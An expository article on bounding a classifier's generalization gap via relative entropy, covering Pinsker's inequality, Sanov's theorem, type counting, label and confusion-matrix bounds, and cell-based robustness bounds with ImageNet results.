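# Bounding a classifier's generalization gap by the relative entropy between the empirical and the true data distribution

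## Risk, empirical distributions and relative entropy

A classifier usually does better on its training data than on new data. A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits this difference. One of several ways to derive such a bound is to measure how closely the training examples resemble the source they came from. If they resemble it closely, no classifier can do very differently on the two. A common measure of this resemblance is relative entropy, a quantity from information theory that machine-learning researchers usually call the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence.

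### Risk and the generalization gap

A classifier is a function that takes an input X, such as a photograph, and returns a guess at its label Y, such as "cat". Learning theory assumes that input-label pairs (X, Y) come independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution, the true distribution P. This strong assumption covers both the n pairs in the training set and any new examples. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, gives the example of a language model that is trained on The Wall Street Journal and then used on Twitter. The usual guarantees do not cover that case because the new text comes from a different distribution.

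A loss function measures how bad each prediction is. Most classification theory uses a loss of 0 for the right label and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. Other losses can make more sense. In Seldin's example of a fire alarm, a false alarm costs 2,000 Danish kroner for the fire brigade and a missed fire costs 3,000,000 for the house. The bounds require only that the loss stay between 0 and a known maximum L, which is 1 for the error rate and 3,000,000 for the alarm. The logarithmic loss, which is used to train most neural networks, has no maximum because it grows without limit as the probability the network gives the correct label approaches zero. A bound that depends on L therefore applies to the network's error rate or to a capped logarithmic loss, but not to the raw training loss.

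The risk of a classifier is its expected loss on a new example drawn from the true data distribution P. We cannot compute the risk because P is unknown, but we can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n training examples. The generalization gap is the risk minus the empirical risk, so when the gap is positive, the empirical risk underestimates the risk. Bounds on the absolute value of the gap are two-sided.

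Terms and definitions vary. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023) calls the two averages "population loss" and "training loss", and also calls the gap "generalization error". *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines the gap as an absolute value in one chapter and as a signed difference in the next.

### Why a test set works and a training set does not

Suppose that somebody hands over a finished classifier together with m fresh examples from P that played no part in making it. The losses on these examples are m independent draws of a random number whose mean is the risk. Estimating the risk is then no harder than estimating the bias of a coin from m flips. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded numbers, puts the test average within

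L · √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

of the risk with probability at least 1 − δ. For the error rate, with 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this comes to 0.014. It makes no difference how large the network is or how its makers trained it.

The same formula, with n in place of m, does not apply to the training set, because Hoeffding's inequality requires a classifier that does not depend on the examples, and training picks the classifier to suit them. Seldin gives an example where the empirical risk is far below the expected risk. A class has 2n students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The learner sees n students at random, possibly with repeats, and may choose any table from ID numbers to "even" or "odd". Some table fits every student in the sample, so the empirical risk is zero. But the sample covers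 at most half of the class, and the table's predictions for the other students are no better than guesses. The expected risk is therefore at least 1/4, and because of the repeats it is nearer 0.30 when the class is large. It does not fall if the sample and the class grow in proportion.

Selecting a classifier by its score can bias that score even when no training is involved. If 1,000 classifiers each guess binary labels by flipping a coin, and all are scored on the same 100 examples, the chance that at least one gets 65 or more right is about 83%. Anyone who picks that classifier and reports its score will report an error rate of 35% or less for a classifier whose risk is 50%. Seldin makes the same point about test sets. If an analyst tries a nearest-neighbour method on the test set, dislikes the result, then tries a neural network and keeps it because it scores better, the analyst has used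 the test set for selection, and the network's score is biased even though the data are still called a test set.

One solution is to prove a uniform bound, which holds simultaneously for every function in a class. Such a bound also covers a function chosen after seeing the data, because that function was already in the class. Most results in the theory differ in which class they use and how much they loosen the bound to cover it.

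### The sample as a distribution

The empirical distribution P̂ puts probability 1/n on each of the n training examples, so an example that occurs twice gets 2/n. The empirical risk is the average loss under P̂, and the risk is the average loss under P. The generalization gap is therefore the difference between two averages of the same function. If P̂ and P are close enough, the gap has to be small whatever the function is.

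The most direct measure of closeness between two distributions is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. When there are finitely many outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) defines it this way.

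The risk is the probability under P that the classifier is wrong, and the empirical risk is the probability of the same event under P̂, so the two differ by at most the total variation distance. For a loss between 0 and L, they differ by at most L times that distance. The argument does not depend on how the classifier was chosen, so the bound holds uniformly over all classifiers. The bound can be loose, because the total variation distance also covers events that no sensible classifier would have as its set of mistakes. In the birthday example, if no student appears twice in the sample, the event "this student is not in the sample" has probability 1/2 under P and 0 under P̂. The total variation distance is 1/2, but a table that guesses on the unseen students has an expected gap of only 1/4. A table that got every unseen student wrong would have a gap of 1/2.

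### Relative entropy

The relative entropy of a distribution A with respect to a distribution B is the average, over outcomes drawn from A, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

D(A‖B) = Σ A(x) · ln( A(x) / B(x) ).

Relative entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is never negative, and it is zero only when A and B are the same.

Take a fair coin that shows 60% heads in some run of flips. The true distribution P gives heads and tails 0.5 each, and the empirical distribution P̂ gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The total variation distance is 0.1. The relative entropy is

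D(P̂‖P) = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.1094 − 0.0893 = 0.0201 nats.

When 60% of the flips are heads, multiplying the relative entropy, 0.0201, by the number of flips and exponentiating gives the ratio of the data's probability under a coin of bias 0.6 to its probability under a fair one. For six heads in ten flips, the ratio is e^(10 × 0.0201), or 1.22, which is hardly evidence of bias. For 600 heads in 1,000 flips, it is about 560 million. The total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases. Relative entropy is the natural measure of how surprising a sample is, and by Sanov's theorem it also sets the exponential rate at which misleading samples become rare as n grows.

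Although people often speak of it as a distance, relative entropy is not one in the strict sense. It violates the triangle inequality, as Seldin notes, and it is asymmetric. For the coin with 60% heads the asymmetry is slight, since D(P‖P̂), with the two distributions exchanged, is 0.0204. It grows as the sample becomes more lopsided:

| Heads in the sample (fair coin) | Total variation | D(P̂‖P) | D(P‖P̂) | √(D(P̂‖P)/2) |
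|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.100 | 0.0201 | 0.0204 | 0.1003 |
| 90% | 0.400 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.429 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.693 | infinite | 0.589 |

The infinite entry in the last row follows from the definition. D(A‖B) is infinite whenever A gives positive probability to something that B rules out. A run of nothing but heads produces a P̂ in which tails are impossible, while under P they turn up half the time. So the order of the arguments matters a great deal in learning, where samples routinely miss things. With finitely many possible outcomes, D(P̂‖P) is always finite, because a sample cannot contain an outcome that P rules out. D(P‖P̂) is infinite as soon as the sample misses a single outcome that could have occurred, as it does with the unseen students. (Continuous inputs spoil even the favourable direction, since P then gives probability zero to each individual point in the sample.)

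### Pinsker's inequality and vacuous bounds

Total variation limits the gap, and relative entropy measures how surprising the sample is. Pinsker's inequality connects them by guaranteeing that the total variation distance between A and B is at most √(D(A‖B)/2). Seldin states it in an equivalent form, using the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. For the coin with 60% heads, the bound is √(0.0201/2) ≈ 0.1003, very close to the true distance of 0.1.

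The last column of the table shows that Pinsker's inequality loosens as the distributions move apart. It can also be loose when they are close, if the outcome is rare. Suppose a coin lands heads 1% of the time but shows 2% heads in the sample. The total variation distance is 0.01 and the relative entropy is 0.0039, so the inequality gives a bound of 0.044, more than four times the actual distance. This weakness matters for classification because good classifiers make few mistakes. Seldin gives a refined version that is much tighter when the probabilities are near zero.

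A bound is vacuous when it is no better than the trivial one. For example, a theorem that puts an error rate below 1.3 is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1. Bounds for neural networks can easily be vacuous. For a finite class of M classifiers, one uniform bound adds √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)) to the training error. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^(32 million) settings, so with n = 50,000 training examples the added term is about 14.9. Zhao finds the same problem with bounds that count parameters, which become informative only when the number of examples is at least on the order of the number of parameters.

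Pinsker's inequality is vacuous whenever the relative entropy is at least 2 nats, including when it is infinite, because its upper bound on the total variation distance is then at least 1, and that distance never exceeds 1. A bound just below 1 is not vacuous but is little more useful, since coin flips achieve an error rate of 0.5 on two classes.

### Two meanings of "information-theoretic"

The phrase "information-theoretic generalization bound" covers two families. Bounds based on D(P̂‖P) compare distributions of data. *Error Bounds of Supervised Classification from Information-Theoretic Perspective* (2024) is a recent example. It calls its approach "data-centered", and in it the relative entropy between the empirical and the true distribution is at least 2/L² times the square of the gap. More often, researchers use the phrase for bounds based on the information that the trained weights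 carry about the training set. Hellström and colleagues trace that line to Russo and Zou (2016) and to Xu and Raginsky (2017), and describe it as treating the learning algorithm as a communication channel from data to hypothesis. The formulas can look alike because both families use relative entropy or closely related quantities. One way to tell them apart is to imagine retraining the network on the same examples with a different optimizer, which may change the information in the weights but does not change D(P̂‖P).

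## Ten labels: deriving the bound step by step

Deriving the basic bound takes a little algebra and some counting when the number of possible outcomes is finite. The labels of a data set are the simplest case. A data set with ten labels and 10,000 examples shows how tight the bound can be, and why a good estimate of the label distribution does not limit a classifier's generalization gap.

### From the gap to the relative entropy

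Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss of a classifier on the pair (x, y), a number between 0 and L. The gap is the sum, over all pairs, of (P(x, y) − P̂(x, y)) · ℓ(x, y). Only the pairs that are more probable under P than under P̂ can push this sum up, and none of them has a loss above L. So the sum is at most L times the total excess of P over P̂ on those pairs, and that excess is exactly the total variation distance (TV). Exchanging P and P̂ gives the same limit for negative gaps. Pinsker's inequality then brings in the relative entropy:

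|gap| ≤ L · TV(P̂, P) ≤ L · √( D(P̂‖P) / 2 ).

The first inequality is uniform, so it also covers the loss of a trained network. It cannot be tightened without further knowledge of the loss, because a loss that equals L on exactly the pairs the sample under-represents, and 0 on all others, has a gap of L · TV.

Chance enters only through D(P̂‖P), which varies from sample to sample. The remaining task is to show that it is rarely large.

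### Sanov's theorem and the counting of types

The mathematician Ivan Sanov published the relevant theorem in Russian in 1957. For a set Π of distributions, it gives the probability that the empirical distribution lands in Π, to first order in the exponent:

Pr( P̂ ∈ Π ) ≈ exp( −n · min D(Q‖P) ), with the minimum over all Q in Π.

*A simple proof of Sanov's theorem* (Csiszár, 2006) makes the "≈" precise with two bounds. As n grows, the probability's exponential decay rate is at least the smallest relative entropy in Π with its boundary included, and at most the smallest one in the interior of Π. For most sets the two bounds agree. They can differ for unusual sets, such as one that contains only the coin with heads probability 1/√2. The share of heads in a sample can never equal 1/√2, which is irrational, so the set's probability is always zero even though the relative entropy to that coin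 is finite.

*Lecture 14* (Weissman, Diamandis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the theorem for three possible outcomes. The distributions on three outcomes form a triangle, and P is a point in it. Requiring some function's sample average to be at least α cuts off part of the triangle along a straight line. If P lies outside that part, the rate of decay is the relative entropy from P to the nearest point in it. An improbable average can arise in many ways, and the most likely of them accounts for nearly all of the probability.

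The usual proof gives a number for a sample of 10,000, which a limit does not. It groups samples by their type, the histogram of outcomes. In *The Method of Types*, Csiszár (1998) traces the ideas behind the proof to papers by Sanov and Wassily Hoeffding, and finds a similar counting argument in Boltzmann's earlier work in statistical physics. Csiszár, János Körner and Katalin Marton developed these ideas into a general method in the 1970s.

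The proof starts from the fact that the order of independent draws does not affect their probability, so all samples of the same type Q are equally probable. Outcome a occurs nQ(a) times in each of them. Multiplying the probabilities of the n draws gives each sample a probability of

exp( −n · (H(Q) + D(Q‖P)) ),

where H(Q) = −Σ Q(a) · ln Q(a) is the entropy of Q. To see how many samples share the type Q, suppose for a moment that the draws came from Q instead of P. Each such sample would then have probability exp(−nH(Q)), since D(Q‖Q) is zero. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so there are at most exp(nH(Q)) samples of type Q. Multiplying the number of samples by the probability of each cancels the entropy:

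Pr( P̂ = Q ) ≤ exp( −n · D(Q‖P) ).

For six heads in ten flips of a fair coin, the bound is 0.82 and the exact probability is 210/1,024, or 0.21. Seldin shows that for coins the bound is at most n + 1 times the exact probability, which is 11 times here.

It remains to count the types. A type is a way of sharing n examples among k labels. Lining up the n examples together with k − 1 dividers produces each type exactly once, so their number is the binomial coefficient C(n+k−1, k−1). Adding up the bound over all types whose relative entropy is ε or more gives the finite-sample form:

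Pr( D(P̂‖P) ≥ ε ) ≤ C(n+k−1, k−1) · e^(−nε).

Oechtering gives the same short proof in lecture slides. With ten labels and 10,000 examples there are about 2.8 × 10³⁰ types, far fewer than the 10^10,000 possible sequences of labels. For fixed k, the number of types grows like a power of n (here n⁹), and the exponential factor eventually outweighs any power of n.

### One classifier fixed in advance

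For a single classifier with zero-one loss, chosen before anyone draws the sample, most of this counting is unnecessary. The only thing that matters about an example is whether the classifier gets it wrong. Let p be the risk, and ask how likely an empirical risk of q or less is, for some q below p. By Sanov's theorem, the rate is the smallest D(Q‖P) among distributions Q under which the classifier errs with probability at most q. The minimum occurs at exactly q, and for such a Q the relative entropy splits into three parts:

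D(Q‖P) = kl(q‖p) + q · D(Q_wrong‖P_wrong) + (1 − q) · D(Q_right‖P_right),

where the subscripts mean "given that the classifier is wrong" and "given that it is right", and

kl(q‖p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

is the binary relative entropy. A Q that scales down P on the mistakes and scales it up elsewhere, without changing the proportions within either group, makes the last two parts zero. Csiszár uses the same rescaling in the general proof of the theorem. The rate is therefore kl(q‖p), and the probability is at most e^(−n · kl(q‖p)) for every n, with no factor for the number of types. This is the Chernoff bound for a coin of bias p. Losses with more than two values have a different rate.

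Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use the two-sided version, in which kl(empirical risk‖risk) is at most ln(2/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. Seldin states the inequality with ln(1/δ), which is right for a deviation in one chosen direction but too strong for both directions together. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, give the example of n flips of a fair coin. The relative entropy between the observed frequencies and the true distribution reaches ln 2 only if all flips come up the same, which happens with probability 2 · 2^(−n), twice the 2^(−n) that the ln(1/δ) version would allow.

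Applying Pinsker's inequality to the binary relative entropy gives Hoeffding's bound. Solving for the risk numerically instead gives a tighter bound when the classifier is good. If the classifier makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a risk bound of 3.4%, and the binary relative entropy gives 2.4%. With no mistakes, the bounds are 1.4% and 0.04%. Dziugaite and Roy report held-out bounds of this kind at around 3% for networks trained on a two-class version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

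### The numbers for ten labels

Now let the outcome be the label alone, with k = 10 possible values. We want to bound the total variation distance between the empirical label distribution of 10,000 examples and the true one. Several methods give a bound that holds with 95% confidence for any true label distribution.

| Method | Bound on D(P̂‖P), in nats | Bound on total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Markov's inequality and the mean of D | 0.0180 | 0.095 |
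| Counting types | 0.0073 | 0.060 |
| Mardia and colleagues | 0.0037 | 0.043 |
| Agrawal | 0.0018 | 0.030 |
| Direct bound on the L1 distance | not used | 0.022 |
| Hoeffding, for one event fixed in advance | not used | 0.014 |

The last row, included only for comparison, bounds the error in the probability of one event, such as "the label is 7", not the total variation distance.

Markov's inequality needs only the mean. Liam Paninski proved in 2003 that the mean of D(P̂‖P) is at most (k − 1)/n, which is 0.0009 here. A non-negative quantity exceeds 20 times its mean with probability at most 1/20, so D is below 0.018 with 95% confidence. The bound gets much worse at higher confidence levels. At a failure probability of one in a million, it limits total variation only to 21, far above the maximum possible value of 1. The bound from counting types rises only from 0.060 to 0.065, because the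 probability in Sanov's theorem decays exponentially.

Counting types also loosens the bound in another way. The logarithm of the number of types is about 70, so the bound on the probability doesn't fall below 1 until ε reaches 0.0070, almost eight times Paninski's limit on the mean. Mardia and colleagues shrink this factor by treating the labels one at a time. They first ask whether an example has label 10, then, if it doesn't, whether it has label 9, and so on. Each question is a coin flip, for which the factor is 2 instead of n + 1. With the results combined, the bound falls below 1 at an ε of 0.0034. When k is small compared with n, the reduction in this threshold tends towards at least a half. In simulations with equally common labels, their bound almost matched the true probabilities when n was small compared with k, and was looser for larger n.

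Agrawal (2019), in *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy*, splits the labels in the same way but bounds a different quantity, the average of e^(tD) over samples, for t between 0 and n. For a coin, this average is at most 1/(1 − t/n), whatever the bias. Each further label contributes one more factor of the same size, so with k labels the average is at most (1 − t/n)^(−(k−1)). Applying Markov's inequality to e^(tD), and choosing the best t, gives for every ε above (k − 1)/n

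Pr( D(P̂‖P) ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−nε) · ( eεn/(k − 1) )^(k−1).

This bound starts to be informative at ε = 0.0009. It reaches 5% at 0.0018, and Pinsker's inequality turns that into 0.030.

A tighter bound on D would improve the result only a little. As n grows with k fixed, the distribution of 2nD approaches a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten labels, its 95% point corresponds to a total variation bound of 0.021. This is an approximation, not a guarantee, and Agrawal shows that the corresponding formula for the average of e^(tD) fails even for two flips of a fair coin. No method can make D negligible, because its mean has a lower limit, which Mardia and colleagues quote as about (k − 1)/(2n) when the labels are equally common and n is at least 15k.

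The best guarantee in the table does not use relative entropy. Weissman, Ordentlich and colleagues proved it in *Inequalities for the L1 Deviation of the Empirical Distribution* (2003), and a simple argument recovers its basic form. Ten labels can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 events, such as "the label is 3, 5 or 8". The sample always matches the true probabilities of two of these, the empty event and the certain one. For each of the other 1,022, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample overstates its probability by t or more to e^(−2nt²). The total variation distance is the largest such overstatement, so it reaches t with probability at most 1,022 · e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 0.05 gives t = 0.022. The 2003 version is tighter when the true distribution is lopsided, and would give about 0.015 if one label had 99% of the probability. For comparison, the average total variation distance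 is about 0.012 when all ten labels are equally common.

Relative entropy also gives a strict limit for rare events, which the table doesn't show. Merging outcomes can only lower relative entropy, so the bound D ≤ 0.0018 also limits the binary relative entropy of every event. If one of the ten labels never occurs in the sample, the total variation bound allows it a true probability of up to 2.2%. Agrawal's bound allows at most 0.18%, and it holds for all labels at once.

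### A balanced training set and a gap of 0.9

The bound of 0.022 on total variation applies only to the distribution of labels. A classifier's loss also depends on the input, so this bound is not a strong guarantee for a ten-class classifier.

Suppose ten classes are equally common under the true distribution, and a training set has exactly 1,000 images of each. The empirical label distribution equals the true one, so the relative entropy and total variation distance between them are both zero. A network that memorises the training set returns the stored label for each training image and guesses one of the ten labels at random for any other image. Its training error is 0. If new images never repeat training images, its risk is 0.9, so its generalization gap is also 0.9.

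Real networks can behave like this. Dziugaite and Roy recall experiments in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) replaced the correct labels of image data sets with random ones. Stochastic gradient descent still brought the training error close to zero, with only a little more computation. One of the data sets was CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 50,000 training images. If each label is drawn uniformly at random, independently of the image, every classifier errs on 90% of new pairs, so a network that fits the training labels has a gap of about 0.9. Yet by the direct bound, the label distribution of 50,000 examples is within 0.010 of the true distribution.

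### The chain rule

The relative entropy that limits a classifier's gap is the one between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. To compare it with the relative entropy of the labels, write the probability of a pair as the probability of its label times the probability of the input given that label. Taking logarithms and averaging under P̂ gives the chain rule:

D(P̂_XY‖P_XY) = D(P̂_Y‖P_Y) + Σ P̂(y) · D(P̂_X|y‖P_X|y), summed over the labels y.

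The label counts control the first term but give no information about the second. The second term measures how far the distribution of training inputs with a given label is from the true distribution of inputs with that label, averaged over the labels in the sample.

Suppose there are 10 million possible images, all equally likely, with a million for each of the ten labels. The training set holds 1,000 different images of each label. Within a label, P̂ gives each training image a probability of 1/1,000, while P gives it 1/1,000,000, so the relative entropy is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The labels are equally frequent under P̂ and P, so they add 0, and the joint relative entropy is also 6.9 nats. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by 1.86, which is vacuous because that distance never exceeds 1. The true distance is 0.999, and the memorising network's gap is 0.899. The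 chain of inequalities has not gone wrong here, since the sample really is far from the source and some classifiers really do have a gap close to 1.

Conditioning on the inputs instead of the labels splits the relative entropy into a term for the inputs and a term for the labels given the inputs. Each image here has only one correct label, so the second term is zero and the first equals the full 6.9 nats.

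More data help only if the number of possible pairs is small. With four yes/no features and ten labels there are 160 possible pairs. The direct bound then puts the joint total variation distance below 0.075 for 10,000 examples, which limits the gap of every possible classifier on that data, memorising ones included. With 20 yes/no features there are about 10 million pairs, and the same formula gives 19. Black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels already number about 10²³⁶. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) gives the general scaling. With d possible outcomes, a sample of order d/ε² is enough to bring the total variation distance down to ε, and with infinitely many outcomes no sample size works for every distribution. (For continuous inputs, the second term of the chain rule is infinite.)

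### What counts of labels and errors can bound

Label counts bound the error of a rule that ignores the input. A rule that always answers "7" is wrong whenever the label is not 7, so its gap is at most the total variation distance between the label distributions. This holds even if someone chooses the answer after looking at the counts. Since there are only ten such rules, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each gives 0.017 instead of 0.022. The larger value comes from covering over a thousand events, when these rules require only ten.

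For an ordinary classifier, label counts control one part of the gap. Let r(y) be the classifier's true error rate on examples with label y, and r̂(y) its error rate on the training examples with that label. Then

gap = Σ (P(y) − P̂(y)) · r(y) + Σ P̂(y) · (r(y) − r̂(y)).

The first sum comes from the training set having too many or too few examples of some classes, and it never exceeds the total variation distance between the label distributions. The second comes from the classifier doing better on training examples than on new ones of the same class. For the memorising network, the first sum is 0 and the second is 0.9.

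Held-out data can support a stronger statement. If a classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the held-out examples, each example yields a pair of labels, the true one and the predicted one. With ten classes there are 100 possible pairs, and their counts form the confusion matrix. The inputs no longer appear, so the problem again has a finite set of outcomes, now with k = 100. For 10,000 held-out examples, the direct bound puts the total variation distance between the observed and the true confusion matrix below 0.060, and Agrawal's bound combined with Pinsker's inequality puts it below 0.079. Multiplying either bound by L limits the error in the average loss for every table of losses up to L, even one the user chooses after seeing the counts. For a single table fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.014 · L.

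When one kind of mistake is rare and expensive, the relative entropy is more useful than the total variation distance. In Seldin's fire-alarm example, a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner, and the two classes give four kinds of outcome. If a test on 10,000 held-out cases contains no missed fires, the direct bound on total variation is 0.017, so missed fires could cost up to about 50,000 kroner per case on average. Agrawal's bound for k = 4 limits the relative entropy to 0.00094, so the probability of a missed fire is at most 0.094% and the average cost is at most about 2,800 kroner.

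None of this applies to a confusion matrix computed on the training set. The memorising network's training matrix has every count on the diagonal. Sanov's theorem and the counting of types, like Hoeffding's inequality, need independent draws, and the pairs of true and predicted labels are not independent when the classifier was fitted to the same examples.

Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj (2024), in *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound*, get around this by bounding the relative entropy between the observed and the true probabilities of a finite list of error types, which can be the entries of the confusion matrix. They point out that this implies bounds on all weighted sums of the error probabilities, which hold simultaneously with the same confidence as the original bound. Their PAC-Bayes bound applies to a classifier with randomly drawn weights and remains valid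 on its own training data, but it has an extra term that loosens it as the distribution of the weights moves away from one chosen before training. An earlier paper, *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification* (2012), also gives a PAC-Bayes bound, but it leaves out the correct predictions on the diagonal and measures the difference between the observed and true confusion matrices by the operator norm instead of relative entropy.

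## Continuous inputs: an infinite divergence and its repairs

The basic bound is useful only if D(P̂‖P) is finite. It is finite for labels or yes/no features, but many inputs are continuous measurements, for which P has a density. P then gives probability zero to every training example, so D(P̂‖P) and D(P‖P̂) are both infinite.

Bounding the gap directly by the total variation distance, without Pinsker's inequality, does not solve the problem. The event "the input is one of the n training inputs" has probability 1 under P̂ and 0 under P, so the total variation distance is 1 for every n, and the bound guarantees only that the gap is at most L. Assuming that the possible examples are countable, as Suzuki and Wang do, removes the infinite divergence, but the total variation distance can still be close to 1, as it was for the 10 million images.

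### Why Sanov's theorem still holds

Sanov's theorem remains true for continuous inputs because its bound depends on the smallest relative entropy over a set of distributions, not on the relative entropy of P̂ itself. Suppose that inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and that a classifier fixed in advance errs exactly when the input is below 0.2, so its risk is 20%. Its empirical risk is 10% or less when P̂ lies in the set of distributions that give inputs below 0.2 a probability of at most 0.1. Every empirical distribution in that set is infinitely far from P, but the set also contains distributions with densities. The nearest of these halves the density below 0.2 and raises it by an eighth elsewhere. Its relative entropy is 0.0367 nats, so with 1,000 examples the probability of an empirical risk of 10% or less is at most about 10⁻¹⁶.

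The theorem gives no help with the set that the basic bound needs, which contains all distributions with D(Q‖P) of at least ε. With continuous inputs P̂ always falls in this set. That does not contradict the theorem, whose upper bound on the probability uses the set with its boundary included. P itself lies on the boundary, since a distribution on enough separate points can match P's probabilities for any finite list of events as closely as one likes. The smallest relative entropy is therefore zero, and the theorem predicts no decay. (Foggo and colleagues apply Sanov's theorem to a trained network by a different route, which assumes that training responds continuously to the data.)

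### Cells fixed in advance

One repair is to coarsen the data by dividing the space of examples into K cells before drawing the sample, and comparing only the probabilities that P̂ and P give to the cells. The relative entropy between these two histograms, D_cells, is finite, and the bounds for ten labels apply to it with K in place of 10.

The losses inside each cell need separate treatment. Let a_i be the classifier's average loss in cell C_i under P, and â_i its average loss on the training examples there. Then

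gap = Σ (P(C_i) − P̂(C_i)) · a_i + Σ P̂(C_i) · (a_i − â_i).

This is the earlier split by label, with cells in place of labels. The first sum is at most L times the total variation distance between the histograms. Let v be the largest difference between the loss on a training example and the loss anywhere else in its cell. The second sum cannot exceed v, so

|gap| ≤ v + L · √( D_cells / 2 ).

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, proved a bound of this kind using a direct inequality for the histogram instead of relative entropy. Their second term is L · √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n), and using the total variation distance halves this term. They call a learning algorithm robust if v is small for a fixed set of cells.

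For the error rate, a cell that the decision boundary crosses can have v = 1, because the zero-one loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. Xu and Mannor address this with a margin. If every training input lies at least γ from the boundary, the cells are narrower than γ, and inputs with different labels fall in different cells, then v is zero.

The bound works with few features. Suppose there are two classes and 60,000 examples, every feature lies between 0 and 1, and the loss also lies between 0 and 1 and changes by no more than the largest change in any feature. With two features, a grid of 17 by 17 squares for each class gives a bound of 0.12 at 95% confidence. With ten features and two bins for each, the bound is 0.61. With 20 features, every grid gives a vacuous bound, because two bins per feature already make too many cells and leaving any feature undivided allows v to reach 1.

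An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Dividing each pixel's brightness range into two bins gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶, and including the labels gives ten times as many. For 60,000 training images, the histogram term is then about 10¹¹⁶. The cells are still large, because two images in the same cell can differ by half the brightness range in every pixel.

Finer cells reduce v only if the network is smooth. Xu and Mannor bound v for a network with one output whose loss is the absolute error. If the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron sum to at most α, and the activation function never increases the difference between two inputs, then v is at most α^depth times the cell width. With α = 2 and five layers, keeping v below 0.1 takes 320 bins per pixel, which makes about 10¹⁹⁶⁴ cells.

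### Counting only the occupied cells

Most of those cells never receive an example. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replaced the number of cells K by the number T of cells that contain training examples. The difficulty is to limit the probability of all the empty cells together. They do it indirectly: the probabilities of all cells add up to 1, so a lower bound on the occupied cells is an upper bound on the empty ones. K survives only inside a logarithm, and the histogram term becomes L times

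(√2 + 1) · √( T ln(2K/δ) / n ) + 2T ln(2K/δ) / n.

For two bins per pixel, this is a huge improvement on 10¹¹⁶, but not enough. The logarithm is about 549, so the term falls below 1 only if the 60,000 digits occupy at most 11 cells, and the ten labels already require at least ten cells.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also reduced K directly, by randomly projecting images onto three dimensions and dividing that space into 100 cells. In their tests on real image sets, training data occupied fewer than 30 of them. They describe their bound as significantly tighter in this case too, but its constants make it looser. With T = 30, n = 60,000 and 95% confidence, their formula gives 0.16, while Xu and Mannor's gives 0.049 with all 100 cells counted. Both bounds also depend on the same v, which the experiments did not measure. Three random projections put very different images into the same cell, so v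 may well be close to its maximum.

Because v is a maximum, one cell with high sensitivity can make the bound too large to be useful. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) replaces v with an average of the cells' sensitivities, weighted by each cell's share of the training examples. High sensitivity in a few cells that hold few examples then adds little to the bound.

### A bound without the smoothness term

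Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, try to remove v altogether. They assume only independent examples and a bounded loss, and apply their bound to networks of up to 645 million parameters exactly as trained. They start from the same two sums. For the first they use a lemma from Kawaguchi and colleagues. For the second they substitute a term that depends on how P spreads over the cells. With probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, according to their theorem,

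risk ≤ empirical risk + L · √( u · ln(1/δ₁) / (2n²) ) + g, with u = γn + γ²n² · Σ P(C_i)².

Here γ ≥ 1 is a free constant, subject to a mild condition on δ₁. The distributional term u is smallest when all cells are equally probable. Even then, its contribution does not vanish as n grows if K stays fixed. With 200 equal cells and δ₁ = 0.04, it stays above 0.09 · L. Than and Phan suggest letting K grow like √n, so that the whole addition shrinks like n^(−1/4).

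The term g contains the local losses:

g = √( ln(2K/δ₂) / n ) · Σ √(n_i/n) · (a_o + √2 · a_i) + ( 2 ln(2K/δ₂) / n ) · Σ (a_o + a_i).

The sums run over the occupied cells, n_i is the number of training examples in cell i, and a_o is the largest average loss in any empty cell. g is lower when the network makes its errors in cells with few examples. The true probabilities and local losses are unknown, so a second theorem replaces the probabilities with observed frequencies plus an allowance, and every local loss with L.

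Than and Phan computed this second version for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, a set of 1,281,167 labelled photographs, with K = 200 and 95% confidence. They built the cells in three ways: around random points in pixel space, around random points in the feature space of a trained ResNet-18 network, and by clustering the separate ImageNet validation images. All 90 bounds are below 100%. Four of the networks show the range (all values are error rates in percent):

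| Network | Training | Test | Bound, random pixel cells | Bound, validation clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT L/16 V1 | 3.5 | 20.3 | 40.1 | 30.0 |
| ConvNeXt Large | 3.8 | 15.6 | 40.5 | 30.3 |
| ResNet-50 V1 | 13.1 | 23.9 | 49.8 | 39.6 |
| VGG13 BN | 19.2 | 28.4 | 55.9 | 45.7 |

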